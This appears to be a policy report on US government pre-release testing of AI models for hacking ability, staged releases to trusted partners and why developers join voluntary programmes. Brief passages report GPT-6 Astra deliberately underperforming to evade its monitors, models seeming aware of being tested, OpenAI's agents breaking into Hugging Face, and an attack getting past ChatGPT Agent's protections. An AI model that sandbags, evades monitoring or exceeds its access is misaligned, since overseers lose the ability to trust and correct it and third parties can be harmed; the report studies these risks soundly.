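To judge risk from a score, someone has to compare it with a threshold and then consider who will have the model and with what safeguards. OpenAI's thresholds are public, unlike the NSA's. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, rates hacking ability as "Critical" if a model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

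Zero Energy comes close to directly testing the second condition, and AISI believes the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. It is weaker evidence for the first condition, which concerns "many" real systems, because it simulates only one network.

OpenAI released both models despite a Critical rating. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on early results, the company could not rule out critical abilities in Astra. OpenAI therefore paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules, and said it would work with government agencies to test it. On September 3, 27 days later, it released GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards. An agency that waited for proof of critical abilities would have acted later than OpenAI did on the same results.

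Part of a risk judgement also depends on how much the models would help a human attacker, which Zorz notes AISI's test did not measure. But the median cost was $168, so money would deter few attackers who got hold of a version without safeguards.

### What CAISI has published, and what testing has fixed

Most of CAISI's recent public evaluations are of foreign models. In 2026 it published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and, jointly with its British counterpart AISI, Kimi K3. In late 2024, under its earlier name, CAISI worked with AISI to test OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

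CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the Chinese model look worst. In its own report, DeepSeek had presented the model as competitive with the American leaders, but the model did worse than that report suggested on some tests DeepSeek had not reported, including one for hacking and a software engineering test that CAISI had kept private. In July CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December.

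These evaluations are good evidence that an independent tester with private questions can correct a developer's claims. They help little in judging what CAISI finds in unreleased American models. For information about those models, the public depends mainly on the developers' system cards and on AISI.

In the clearest public case of a repair, from 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and showed that an attack using them got past the protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Meanwhile, AISI was testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse roughly every week, with access to tools that the public did not have. In both cases, testers found specific flaws that engineers can fix, which is different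 from measuring how dangerous a model is.

Cases in which government testing changed a model before its release are harder to find. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the company then launched the model with tighter safeguards. But OpenAI had already strengthened its protections in September, when it rated the previous Astra model Critical. AISI finished testing on November 13, and OpenAI published the system card on November 17. The British result may have confirmed a decision that OpenAI had largely made.

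### What a clean result proves

Suppose the testers had seen only failures. If a model has a chance *p* of succeeding in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails 60 times in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. The highest success rate still compatible with 60 failures, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

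Sixty failures therefore leave a success rate of up to about 5% possible. (A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of failures.)

A rate that low can still matter, because an attacker may try many more times than the testers did. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 55% chance of failing all 60, so the testers would probably see nothing. Over 500 tries, the chance of at least one success is

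1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993,

or about 99%. At $168 a try, 500 tries would cost $84,000, which is within reach of a criminal gang, let alone a foreign intelligence service.

More attempts would narrow this gap. To rule out a 1% success rate at the same confidence, testers need 299 attempts that all fail. If each attempt took as long and cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, and the testers ran 12 at a time, testing one task would take about 16 of the 30 days and cost about $50,000.

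However, the calculation accounts only for bad luck. If the testers chose the wrong tools or set the token limit too low, all 299 attempts could fail for the same reason, and another thousand would add no information. The Decoder notes in an article on open-weight models that AISI's ranges can't show whether a model fails because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. A human attacker who supplied the plan might overcome the second weakness.

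*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, provides a real example of a clean result. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved an "Elite" challenge, although Astra's success rate on "Hard" challenges was 39%, up from Sol's 17%. How reassuring this is depends on how many Elite challenges there were and how often the models tried them. It also depends on whether the labels match the challenges' actual difficulty, since Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones (14%).

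### What the thirty days leave out

A good test takes months to build, even if it takes only days to run. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure its Zero Energy cyber range. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

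Tests quickly become too easy for new models. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability, measured in human expert time, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, it more than doubles in the time testers take to build a range like Zero Energy. American testers can therefore use their 30 days well only if they have hard enough tests ready when the model arrives. Steady funding between reviews would help them more than a longer window.

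The developer may also change the model after testing. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the first version. With ten attempts each, that difference could easily be due to chance. But the later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, in 3 of 10 attempts.

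OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and the newer model needed less than half the time and money on Zero Energy. A review of the September model would have been out of date by Thanksgiving. The Decoder reports that AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of better programming and autonomy, so an update that isn't aimed at hacking could also make a review out of date. New products can leave gaps in a review too. On September 29 OpenAI added a section to its system card on "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. A tester who had seen only the model in August could not have tried them.

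Some models show signs of knowing that they are being tested. OpenAI found that when GPT-6 Astra was pushed to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected.

### Assessors from outside government

Private organizations also test unreleased models. Before launching GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI gave the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio several versions of the model, including a helpful-only version and two with safeguards. Irregular tested the model's hacking ability. Each had roughly the access a government tester needs for a capability test, but only for one model and in one field.

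Anthropic and OpenAI went further in autumn 2026 and admitted independent assessors on a continuing basis. If the terms allow it, such assessors can follow a model through training, see how staff use it and test it again after an update. A government team that receives a nearly finished model for 30 days can do none of this. But the company negotiates what outside assessors may see and publish, and they lack the NSA's access to classified information about foreign hackers.

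The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. It objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The centres have secure premises and do not depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. The paper acknowledges that another assessor would take extra time. A 30-day review has little time to spare, so the centres would probably be most useful if they checked the benchmark before any model arrived.

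### What a legal mandate would change

A law could remove the limits that exist because testing needs the developer's consent. It could require every developer above a threshold to take part, supply a helpful-only version of its model, and hand over training documents and records of its own tests. It could give testers 60 days instead of 30, or give them access during training. It could also require a new test after a substantial update, though someone would have to define "substantial", and developers change their products every few weeks.

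A legal mandate would add little to what testers learn from developers that already cooperate as fully as OpenAI did with AISI. AISI produced its November result without any power to compel OpenAI, using a range it had ready and a version of the model that OpenAI had agreed to provide. A mandate would matter more for a company that refuses testing or offers only the customer version of its model. Even then, it would not make a simulated network behave like a real company's, let testers know whether they have drawn out everything a model can do, or supply the experts who build the ranges and read the records.

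Compulsory approval would also need a pass mark, which voluntary testing can do without. Testers can never show that a model's chance of success is zero, so a legislature or agency would have to decide how small a chance is acceptable. Ruling out a success rate of 0.1% on a single task takes 2,995 straight failures, or about $500,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. A government could afford that, but it would still have to decide which tasks to run and what to do about a model that succeeded once.

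## Choosing who gets a new model early

If a software company and a criminal get a new model on the same day, the criminal has the easier job. The criminal may need only one exploitable flaw to break in, while the company has to find as many flaws as it can, write a patch for each and wait for customers to install the patches. A staged release gives some defenders a head start on this work.

The benefit of the head start depends on how many flaws the defenders repair. Someone also has to choose the defenders, and a month of exclusive access to the best available model is worth money to those chosen.

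### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried staged release two months before the order. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside companies and foundations that received Claude Mythos Preview in April, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use for security work. One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

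Repairing the flaws was harder than finding them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by May 22. Anthropic was also scanning open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

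In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. Anthropic answers the first complaint by saying that most of the reports were recent and that it normally allows 90 days before disclosing a flaw. Withholding the details of unpatched flaws is sensible, but it means outsiders can't check the total of 10,000.

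On June 2, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners also had to meet its security requirements. This is a rough standard, but the government has published nothing comparable for its own choices.

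### Partner selection under the order, and Gold Eagle

The White House order leaves developers and the government to choose trusted partners together, to promote secure innovation and better protect critical infrastructure. It sets no criteria for choosing partners, no limit on their number and no procedure for when a developer and an official disagree.

A separate part of the order set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. If 50 companies scan the same open-source library with the same model, its maintainers may get 50 reports of one flaw. The clearinghouse is meant to divide up the scanning, confirm that flaws are real and decide which patches are most urgent, so it addresses the bottleneck Anthropic ran into. The administration launched it as Gold Eagle on July 14, 12 days after the order's deadline. The Treasury houses it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported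 clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, and open-source software providers take part.

GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* argues that the clearinghouse will work only if companies trust it enough to share what they find. Companies have some reason to hesitate, because the order gives the NSA a part in forming the clearinghouse, and the NSA can use unpatched flaws to hack foreign networks.

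Three days after the launch, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the government had begun deciding which companies could use new models. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen the members of its own cybersecurity programme, Daybreak. One person told CNBC that the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future releases of this kind. A person familiar with the matter also said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of these decisions. A White House official replied that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases.

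The report's broader claim, that officials were vetting customers, is much better supported than its claim about Gold Eagle. Officials had already vetted customers three weeks earlier with GPT-5.6, but neither the order nor the White House's launch announcement, *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), gives the clearinghouse any role in choosing partners.

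### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and knew it might have to stagger the release. In late June the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked the company to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also wanted to know that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

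On June 26 OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. It had not expected the government to approve each customer or to keep the number that low, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it limited the launch at the government's request, and that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of approved organisations on the same day.

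It is not entirely clear how much say officials had over the list. OpenAI's announcement describes partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI only sent over their names. But the company also said that the government had approved the first customers. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that, by OpenAI's account, the company shared names and the government gave feedback. Most likely OpenAI proposed the customers and officials could object to them. OpenAI did not identify the companies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and the framework that might have contained selection criteria did not exist yet.

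CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". The official was right about the law, but *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself said it had received a green light. Altman did not say what the changes were. He approved of government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

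The 13-day preview was too short to give defenders much of a head start. If a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch, the average for open-source volunteers, a partner that found one on the first day would still have been working on it when the public got the model. Companies fixing their own code can be faster. The delay makes more sense as extra time to test the safeguards. OpenAI wanted to learn whether its filters stopped misuse without blocking legitimate work, and officials had asked for the limit partly because of doubts about safeguards. But if testing was the main purpose, the partners did not need to be the organisations with the most important software to repair.

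OpenAI also released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in stages, starting in September with selected cybersecurity and enterprise customers, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

### The dispute over the partner list

De Mooy estimates that about 100 organisations had early access by early August, and nobody had published the rules for joining them. She calls the arrangement industrial policy without accountability. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

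Partners want early access for more than security work. GPT-5.6 also writes software and does office work, and OpenAI's announcement didn't limit the preview to finding security flaws. A partner could have used the two-week preview to improve its own products while its competitors waited. Glasswing carried less of this risk because Anthropic provided the model for defensive work, although enforcing that limit would require Anthropic to monitor how partners used the model.

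Other critics worry about favouritism. Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute, warned in an interview carried by PBS that the government could "weaponize" its discretion under the order against companies it is fighting with, such as Anthropic. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical in which officials secretly give the Republican National Committee a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. Neither cites a case of such favouritism. But because the list and the criteria are both secret, a rejected company would struggle to tell favouritism from an ordinary security judgement.

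Small firms don't even know whom to ask. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its meetings on the framework. More than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked for the framework to be published, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories. It is also unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Excluding allies would weaken the defence, since hospitals and banks in Europe run much of the same software as American ones.

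The best argument for a short list is that every new partner is another place where access can leak. Suppose each partner has a 0.5% chance of letting an attacker use the model during the preview, and the risks are independent. With 20 partners, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 0.095,

or about 10%. With 200 partners it is about 63%. The developer of a closed model can cut off a stolen account once it notices the theft, so a leak need not ruin the whole exercise. Still, an early-access programme that admits everyone is just a public release.

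This is a reason to give early access to only a small group, but that group can't do all the repairs. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers will eventually need the most advanced security tools. It therefore makes sense to start with companies whose software many others use, because a single patch from them protects all their customers.

Confidentiality is a weaker reason for secrecy. A company may not want rivals to know which AI supplier it uses, and a public list could show attackers which organisations to target to get access to the model. But Anthropic named its 11 main partners on the first day of Glasswing. The government could also publish its selection criteria, and how many organisations of each type it had admitted, without naming any of them.

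### Two hospital software firms

Suppose two competing firms, Alder and Birch, sell patient-record software to hospitals. A new model can find 200 serious flaws in each firm's product, and each firm can patch five a day. Alder becomes a trusted partner and gets the model 30 days before the public. Birch and the attackers both get it on release day.

Alder has patched 150 flaws by release day and finishes the other 50 in ten more days. Birch has 200 open on release day and needs 40 days to patch them. One way to compare their exposure is to count flaw-days, where one flaw left open for one day after the release counts as one. Since the number of open flaws falls steadily to zero, each total is half the number open on release day multiplied by the days needed to patch them.

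| Firm | Flaws open on release day | Days to finish | Flaw-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, trusted partner | 50 | 10 | 250 |
| Birch, no early access | 200 | 40 | 4,000 |
| Birch, if Alder's finds reach it | 140 | 28 | 1,960 |

Birch's hospitals face 16 times the exposure of Alder's, and their patients had no say in the choice. In practice, both firms' hospitals would be more exposed than this, because they take time to install patches.

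The last row shows what a clearinghouse could do if 60 of the flaws are in open-source components that both firms use. If Alder reports these flaws at once, the maintainers fix them, and Birch installs the fixes before release day, Birch's exposure falls by about half, even though it never uses the model. If Alder doesn't report them, Birch gets no benefit from Alder's head start.

Sharing flaws does not remove Alder's commercial advantage. If a hospital chain is choosing a supplier that month, Alder can show it features built with the new model and mention that it is a trusted partner of the US government, and the resulting contract may run for years. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a note from the law firm Fenwick, warns companies that rely on frontier models about the competitive effects of waiting for access. Officials could reduce the advantage by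 limiting early use to security work, or remove most of it by admitting both firms.

There might be an honest reason to admit only Alder. If Alder's software holds the records of 100 million patients and Birch's holds those of 5 million, Anthropic's standard favours Alder. A rule based on how much harm an attack could do will usually favour the larger company, even if nobody involved is corrupt. Adding that company's competitors would make the rule fairer but the list longer.

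A law requiring government testing would not help Birch if it left officials free to choose the partners. Birch needs to know the selection criteria and have somewhere to apply, and agencies could provide both under the existing order. Since October 6, Anthropic has let security teams apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, and the members of Glasswing are moving into the same programme.

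## Why companies join a programme they are free to refuse

OpenAI disliked the terms on which it released GPT-5.6 in June, yet it let the government review its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, as well. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that this review was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." Economists have tried to explain this kind of cooperation since the 1990s, mostly by studying companies that agree to pollute less than the law allows.

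### The threat behind a voluntary agreement

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator bargaining with a single polluter over how much it will clean up. The polluter has a reason to agree because the legislature may otherwise impose something worse. It may also prefer an agreement because it can choose the cheapest way to comply, an advantage that Segerson and Miceli (1997) stressed in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*.

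In its simplest form, the theory predicts that a company joins if

*C*ᵥ < *p* × *C*ₘ

A company is indifferent between joining and staying out when *p* equals *C*ᵥ / *C*ₘ, where *p* is the probability that the government will use compulsion if the company stays out, *C*ᵥ is the company's cost of joining, and *C*ₘ is what compulsion would cost it.

Suppose a 30-day delay would cost an AI developer $150 million in lost sales, and a forced withdrawal after launch would cost $600 million (both numbers are invented). The developer should accept the delay only if it puts the risk of a forced withdrawal above 150 / 600, or 25%.

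The same numbers show how much the government can ask for. If each day of delay costs the developer $5 million, the longest delay it would accept depends on how seriously it takes the threat.

| Chance of forced withdrawal | Expected loss from staying out | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $30 million | 6 days |
| 25% | $150 million | 30 days |
| 50% | $300 million | 60 days |
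| 90% | $540 million | 108 days |

Companies therefore make weaker commitments when the threat of regulation is weak. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that governments may turn to voluntary programmes because political opposition has ruled out anything tougher. These programmes offer companies "modest technical assistance and positive publicity", which is roughly what the Biden White House could offer in 2023.

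At the other end of the table, the developer would accept more than three months of delay, and its legal right to refuse has little practical value. A law firm warned in a note on Mondaq that taking part under the June order might be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refused would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) goes further and calls the programme a de facto involuntary licensing regime.

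The threat in June came from the Commerce Department, not Congress. The department forced Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as Combs (2026) recounts in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*. Because an agency can act like this in a day and a bill can take years, developers had good reason to raise their estimate of *p*.

The simple formula assumes that joining removes the threat. If it only reduces the threat, the company should compare the cost of joining with the reduction:

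*C*ᵥ < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *C*ₘ

where *p*₀ is the risk if it stays out and *p*₁ the risk if it joins. A developer that would still face a 10% chance of a forced withdrawal after cooperating should join only if the risk of staying out is above 35%.

In June nobody could estimate *p*₁ with much confidence. The Foundation for American Innovation complained that even the administration did not seem to know what would make it comfortable with a broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. This uncertainty seems to have made companies more careful not to offend anyone, although in theory it could put them off joining, since they might accept the delay and suffer the withdrawal anyway. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), summarising Politico's reporting, says that industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case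 it responded with export controls. "It feels like they're walking on eggshells a little bit," said a policy adviser who works with the major developers.

### Free riders and lobbyists

A threat against a whole industry works differently from a threat against one company because each company can leave the effort to others. This cannot happen in Segerson and Miceli's model, where the regulator deals with a single firm or a representative of the industry. Segerson and Wu (2006) point to later work by Dawson and Segerson on industry-wide threats.

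Suppose five AI developers have the same invented costs as before. If none of them joins a voluntary programme, there is a 40% chance that Congress passes a law costing each of them $600 million, and each company that joins lowers this chance by eight percentage points. If all five join, each spends $150 million and avoids an expected loss of $240 million. But a single company's decision to join reduces its own expected loss by only $48 million (0.08 × $600 million), less than a third of what joining costs. Each company would therefore rather leave joining to the other four, and the programme fails.

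An export-control letter addressed to one company avoids this free-rider problem, because Anthropic's rivals could not protect themselves from such letters by relying on Anthropic to cooperate. The model therefore implies that the Commerce Department's threat should increase participation more than the threat of an equally likely and equally burdensome law.

Companies can also try to change the threat. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) models both the strictness of the threatened rule and its chance of passing as outcomes that lobbying helps to decide. The history of the June order fits this model well. After industry complaints and phone calls, the review window shrank from 90 days to 30. At the invented price of $5 million a day, that saves a developer $300 million on every covered model it would have submitted for the full period, and few companies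 would give up that saving to assert their right to refuse.

None of these formulas includes the benefit to the public. A company will accept a useless review if the alternative is expensive enough. Hansen (1997) warned in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements* that such agreements could raise companies' costs and still leave society worse off. High participation is evidence that companies prefer joining to the alternative, but poor evidence that the testing works.

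### Testing, contracts and reputation

OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first testing agreements in August 2024, almost two years before the government forced a model off the market, so fear of compulsion can't be the only reason companies join. The two companies must have expected some benefit from the agreements.

If *B* is the value of these benefits to a company, it joins when *C*ᵥ − *B* < *p* × *C*ₘ. If they are worth $60 million to the developer in the example, its break-even probability falls from 25% to 15%. If they are worth more than $150 million, it joins without any threat.

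Free expert testing, such as CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, is the best documented benefit of joining. Government testers can also know things about foreign hackers that a company can't learn elsewhere. Companies also care who does the testing. In June, OpenAI's Chris Lehane wanted CAISI to do the evaluations, and OpenAI and Anthropic already had a close relationship with it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He was less happy with the order's benchmarking process, which he thought could cause confusion about how closely the NSA would scrutinise models.

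Government business is another plausible motive, particularly for Anthropic. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that after the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, the White House began working on guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and adopt its new models. Anthropic had reason to want good relations with the officials writing that guidance. Axios doesn't report that the officials made testing a condition, so this shows only that the company had a motive.

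The effect on liability is harder to predict. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers, its developer could tell a court that it had let the government test the model first. But if the testers had warned the developer that the model could do this, the hospital's lawyers could use the same review to show that the developer knew. Mondaq's list of what participants get covers confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risks and intellectual property, but not protection from lawsuits. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports doubts about whether the programme can work while the trade-offs for developers are so unclear.

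Comparing what companies accepted before and after June 12 gives a rough idea of how much the threat added. Before then, they let CAISI test unreleased models but kept control of their launch dates and customers. Two weeks afterwards, OpenAI reluctantly let the government approve the first customers for GPT-5.6. Companies seem to have found testing worthwhile even without the threat, but to have accepted restrictions on customers only under pressure. However, GPT-5.6 was also more capable than most of the models CAISI had tested earlier, so OpenAI may have had more reason to be cautious.

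### Pledges in a race between developers

A company deciding whether to delay a model also has to consider its competitors. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies this with a game in which two developers race for a large prize. Each can work safely or unsafely. Safe work costs more, and unsafe work is *s* times as fast. However, a developer that wins by working unsafely has probability *r* of losing everything in a disaster.

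Two unsafe developers finish *s* times sooner than two safe ones but keep the prize only with probability 1 − *r*. Both would do better by working safely if *s*(1 − *r*) < 1, or *r* > 1 − 1/*s*. Even then, they may not, because a developer that cuts corners against a safe rival takes the whole prize. Safe work prevails without intervention only when *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With unsafe work 1.5 times as fast, which is the value used in the paper's examples, the outcomes are:

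- **Risk below 33%:** both developers work unsafely, and both are better off for it.
- **Risk between 33% and 78%:** both would be better off working safely, but competition pushes them to cut corners.
- **Risk above 78%:** both work safely without any outside pressure.

Punishing all unsafe work helps in the middle range but slows useful innovation in the lowest, and a regulator usually can't tell beforehand which range applies. Han and colleagues suggest letting developers choose whether to pledge to work safely, and punishing only those who pledge and then break their word. Developers still have a reason to pledge, because the cautious ones in the model work safely only if their rival has pledged too. In the simulations, this approach improved safety in the middle range more than punishment alone did, without suppressing risk-taking where it was worthwhile.

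The June order lacks both features that make the pledges work. A developer that gives the government 30 days of access gets no promise that its rivals will wait too. The order also sets no penalty for a developer that agrees to take part and then holds something back.

The model also has a serious limitation for national security, because it assumes that a disaster makes the unsafe developer lose its prize but harms no one else. If a released AI system helps someone shut down a power grid, most of the harm falls on people who were never in the race. Counting that harm would shrink the range in which cutting corners is the best outcome, perhaps to nothing.

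### How companies kept their earlier promises

The promises that companies made to the Biden White House are the best test of voluntary commitments without penalties. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether all 16 had kept their promises.

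The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company had arranged outside red-teaming or shared information with the government. They looked for evidence of each indicator in documents the company itself had published by the end of 2024. A company scored one point on an indicator if the evidence was sufficient and zero if it wasn't.

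The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies that had signed earlier also tended to score higher.

The 16 companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, where they averaged 17%. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on all three indicators. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored any points.

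These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe in detail how it guards its weights. Some signatories barely develop models, so the commitment hardly suited them. The 17% therefore probably understates how well companies protected their weights. But with so little disclosed, outsiders still couldn't check one of the most important promises for national security two years after companies made it. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were vague and included no way to monitor them.

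At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made more specific promises. They agreed to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable, to explain what they would do if a model reached those levels, and in extreme cases not to develop or release the model. They also promised to publish safety frameworks covering these points. By late 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included the three Chinese signatories it names, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai.

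So 60% of the companies kept the part of the Seoul promise that is easiest to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks they published on 65 weighted criteria, covering how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and who is responsible for them. The median framework scored only about 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

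That is a harsh standard, since the criteria draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their safety practices. The comparison with peers is fairer, and it suggests that a typical company could have tripled its score without inventing anything new. Stelling and colleagues also found many commitments too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do, or to check afterwards whether it had kept the commitment.

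Both sets of results describe an earlier period, when the researchers had only documents to work with and the government had not yet shown that it would force a model off the market. The frameworks have also started to constrain companies. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the development of Astra in August 2026 because its own framework required it to. OpenAI had already paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and it did not restart one large training run until August 28.

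OpenAI also became more open about weight security. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra describes encrypting saved copies of the model and tightening access to them, which is the sort of evidence Wang and colleagues had looked for. This is one company's behaviour after an embarrassing incident, and OpenAI already had the highest score in 2025, so it is little evidence of how the companies at the bottom of the list would behave. Still, it shows that a developer may accept a costly delay under a rule that it wrote and could have rewritten.

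### Who has taken part since August 2026

OpenAI, with GPT-6 Astra, is the clearest example of a company taking part since officials finished the framework. On August 7 a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the model. In the interview published on September 3, the day of the launch, Altman confirmed that the review had taken place.

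Outsiders know very little else about it. The long safety update that OpenAI published two days before the launch doesn't mention a US government review. Altman didn't say which agencies tested Astra, whether they had a version without safeguards, how long they took or what they found.

The review may have cost OpenAI very little, because the company was already holding Astra back in August to strengthen its safeguards, and any government testing during those weeks would not have added to the delay. In the earlier example, if a developer needs 20 of the 30 days for its own safety work, it loses only ten days of sales to the review. The cost falls from $150 million to $50 million, and the break-even probability falls from 25% to about 8%. Companies that already test their models carefully before release have the least to lose by joining, while a company that normally rushes its models out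 would lose all 30 days of sales. A voluntary programme is therefore likely to attract careful companies more easily than hasty ones.

For three other major models launched since August, participation is not established either way.

| Model | Did its developer have a CAISI testing agreement by May 2026? | US government review before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Yes | Confirmed by Altman |
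| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Yes | Not established |
| Gemini 4 (Google) | Yes | Not established |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | Not among the five companies CAISI named | Not established |

The last column is not evidence that Anthropic, Google or Meta refused. Axios wrote in September that the leading developers were participating. Anthropic and Google both had standing agreements that allowed CAISI to test their models, though an agreement doesn't prove that CAISI tested a particular model. People familiar with the framework had suggested over the summer that Meta's models might not be covered. If Muse Wonder fell below the classified threshold, there was no review for Meta to refuse.

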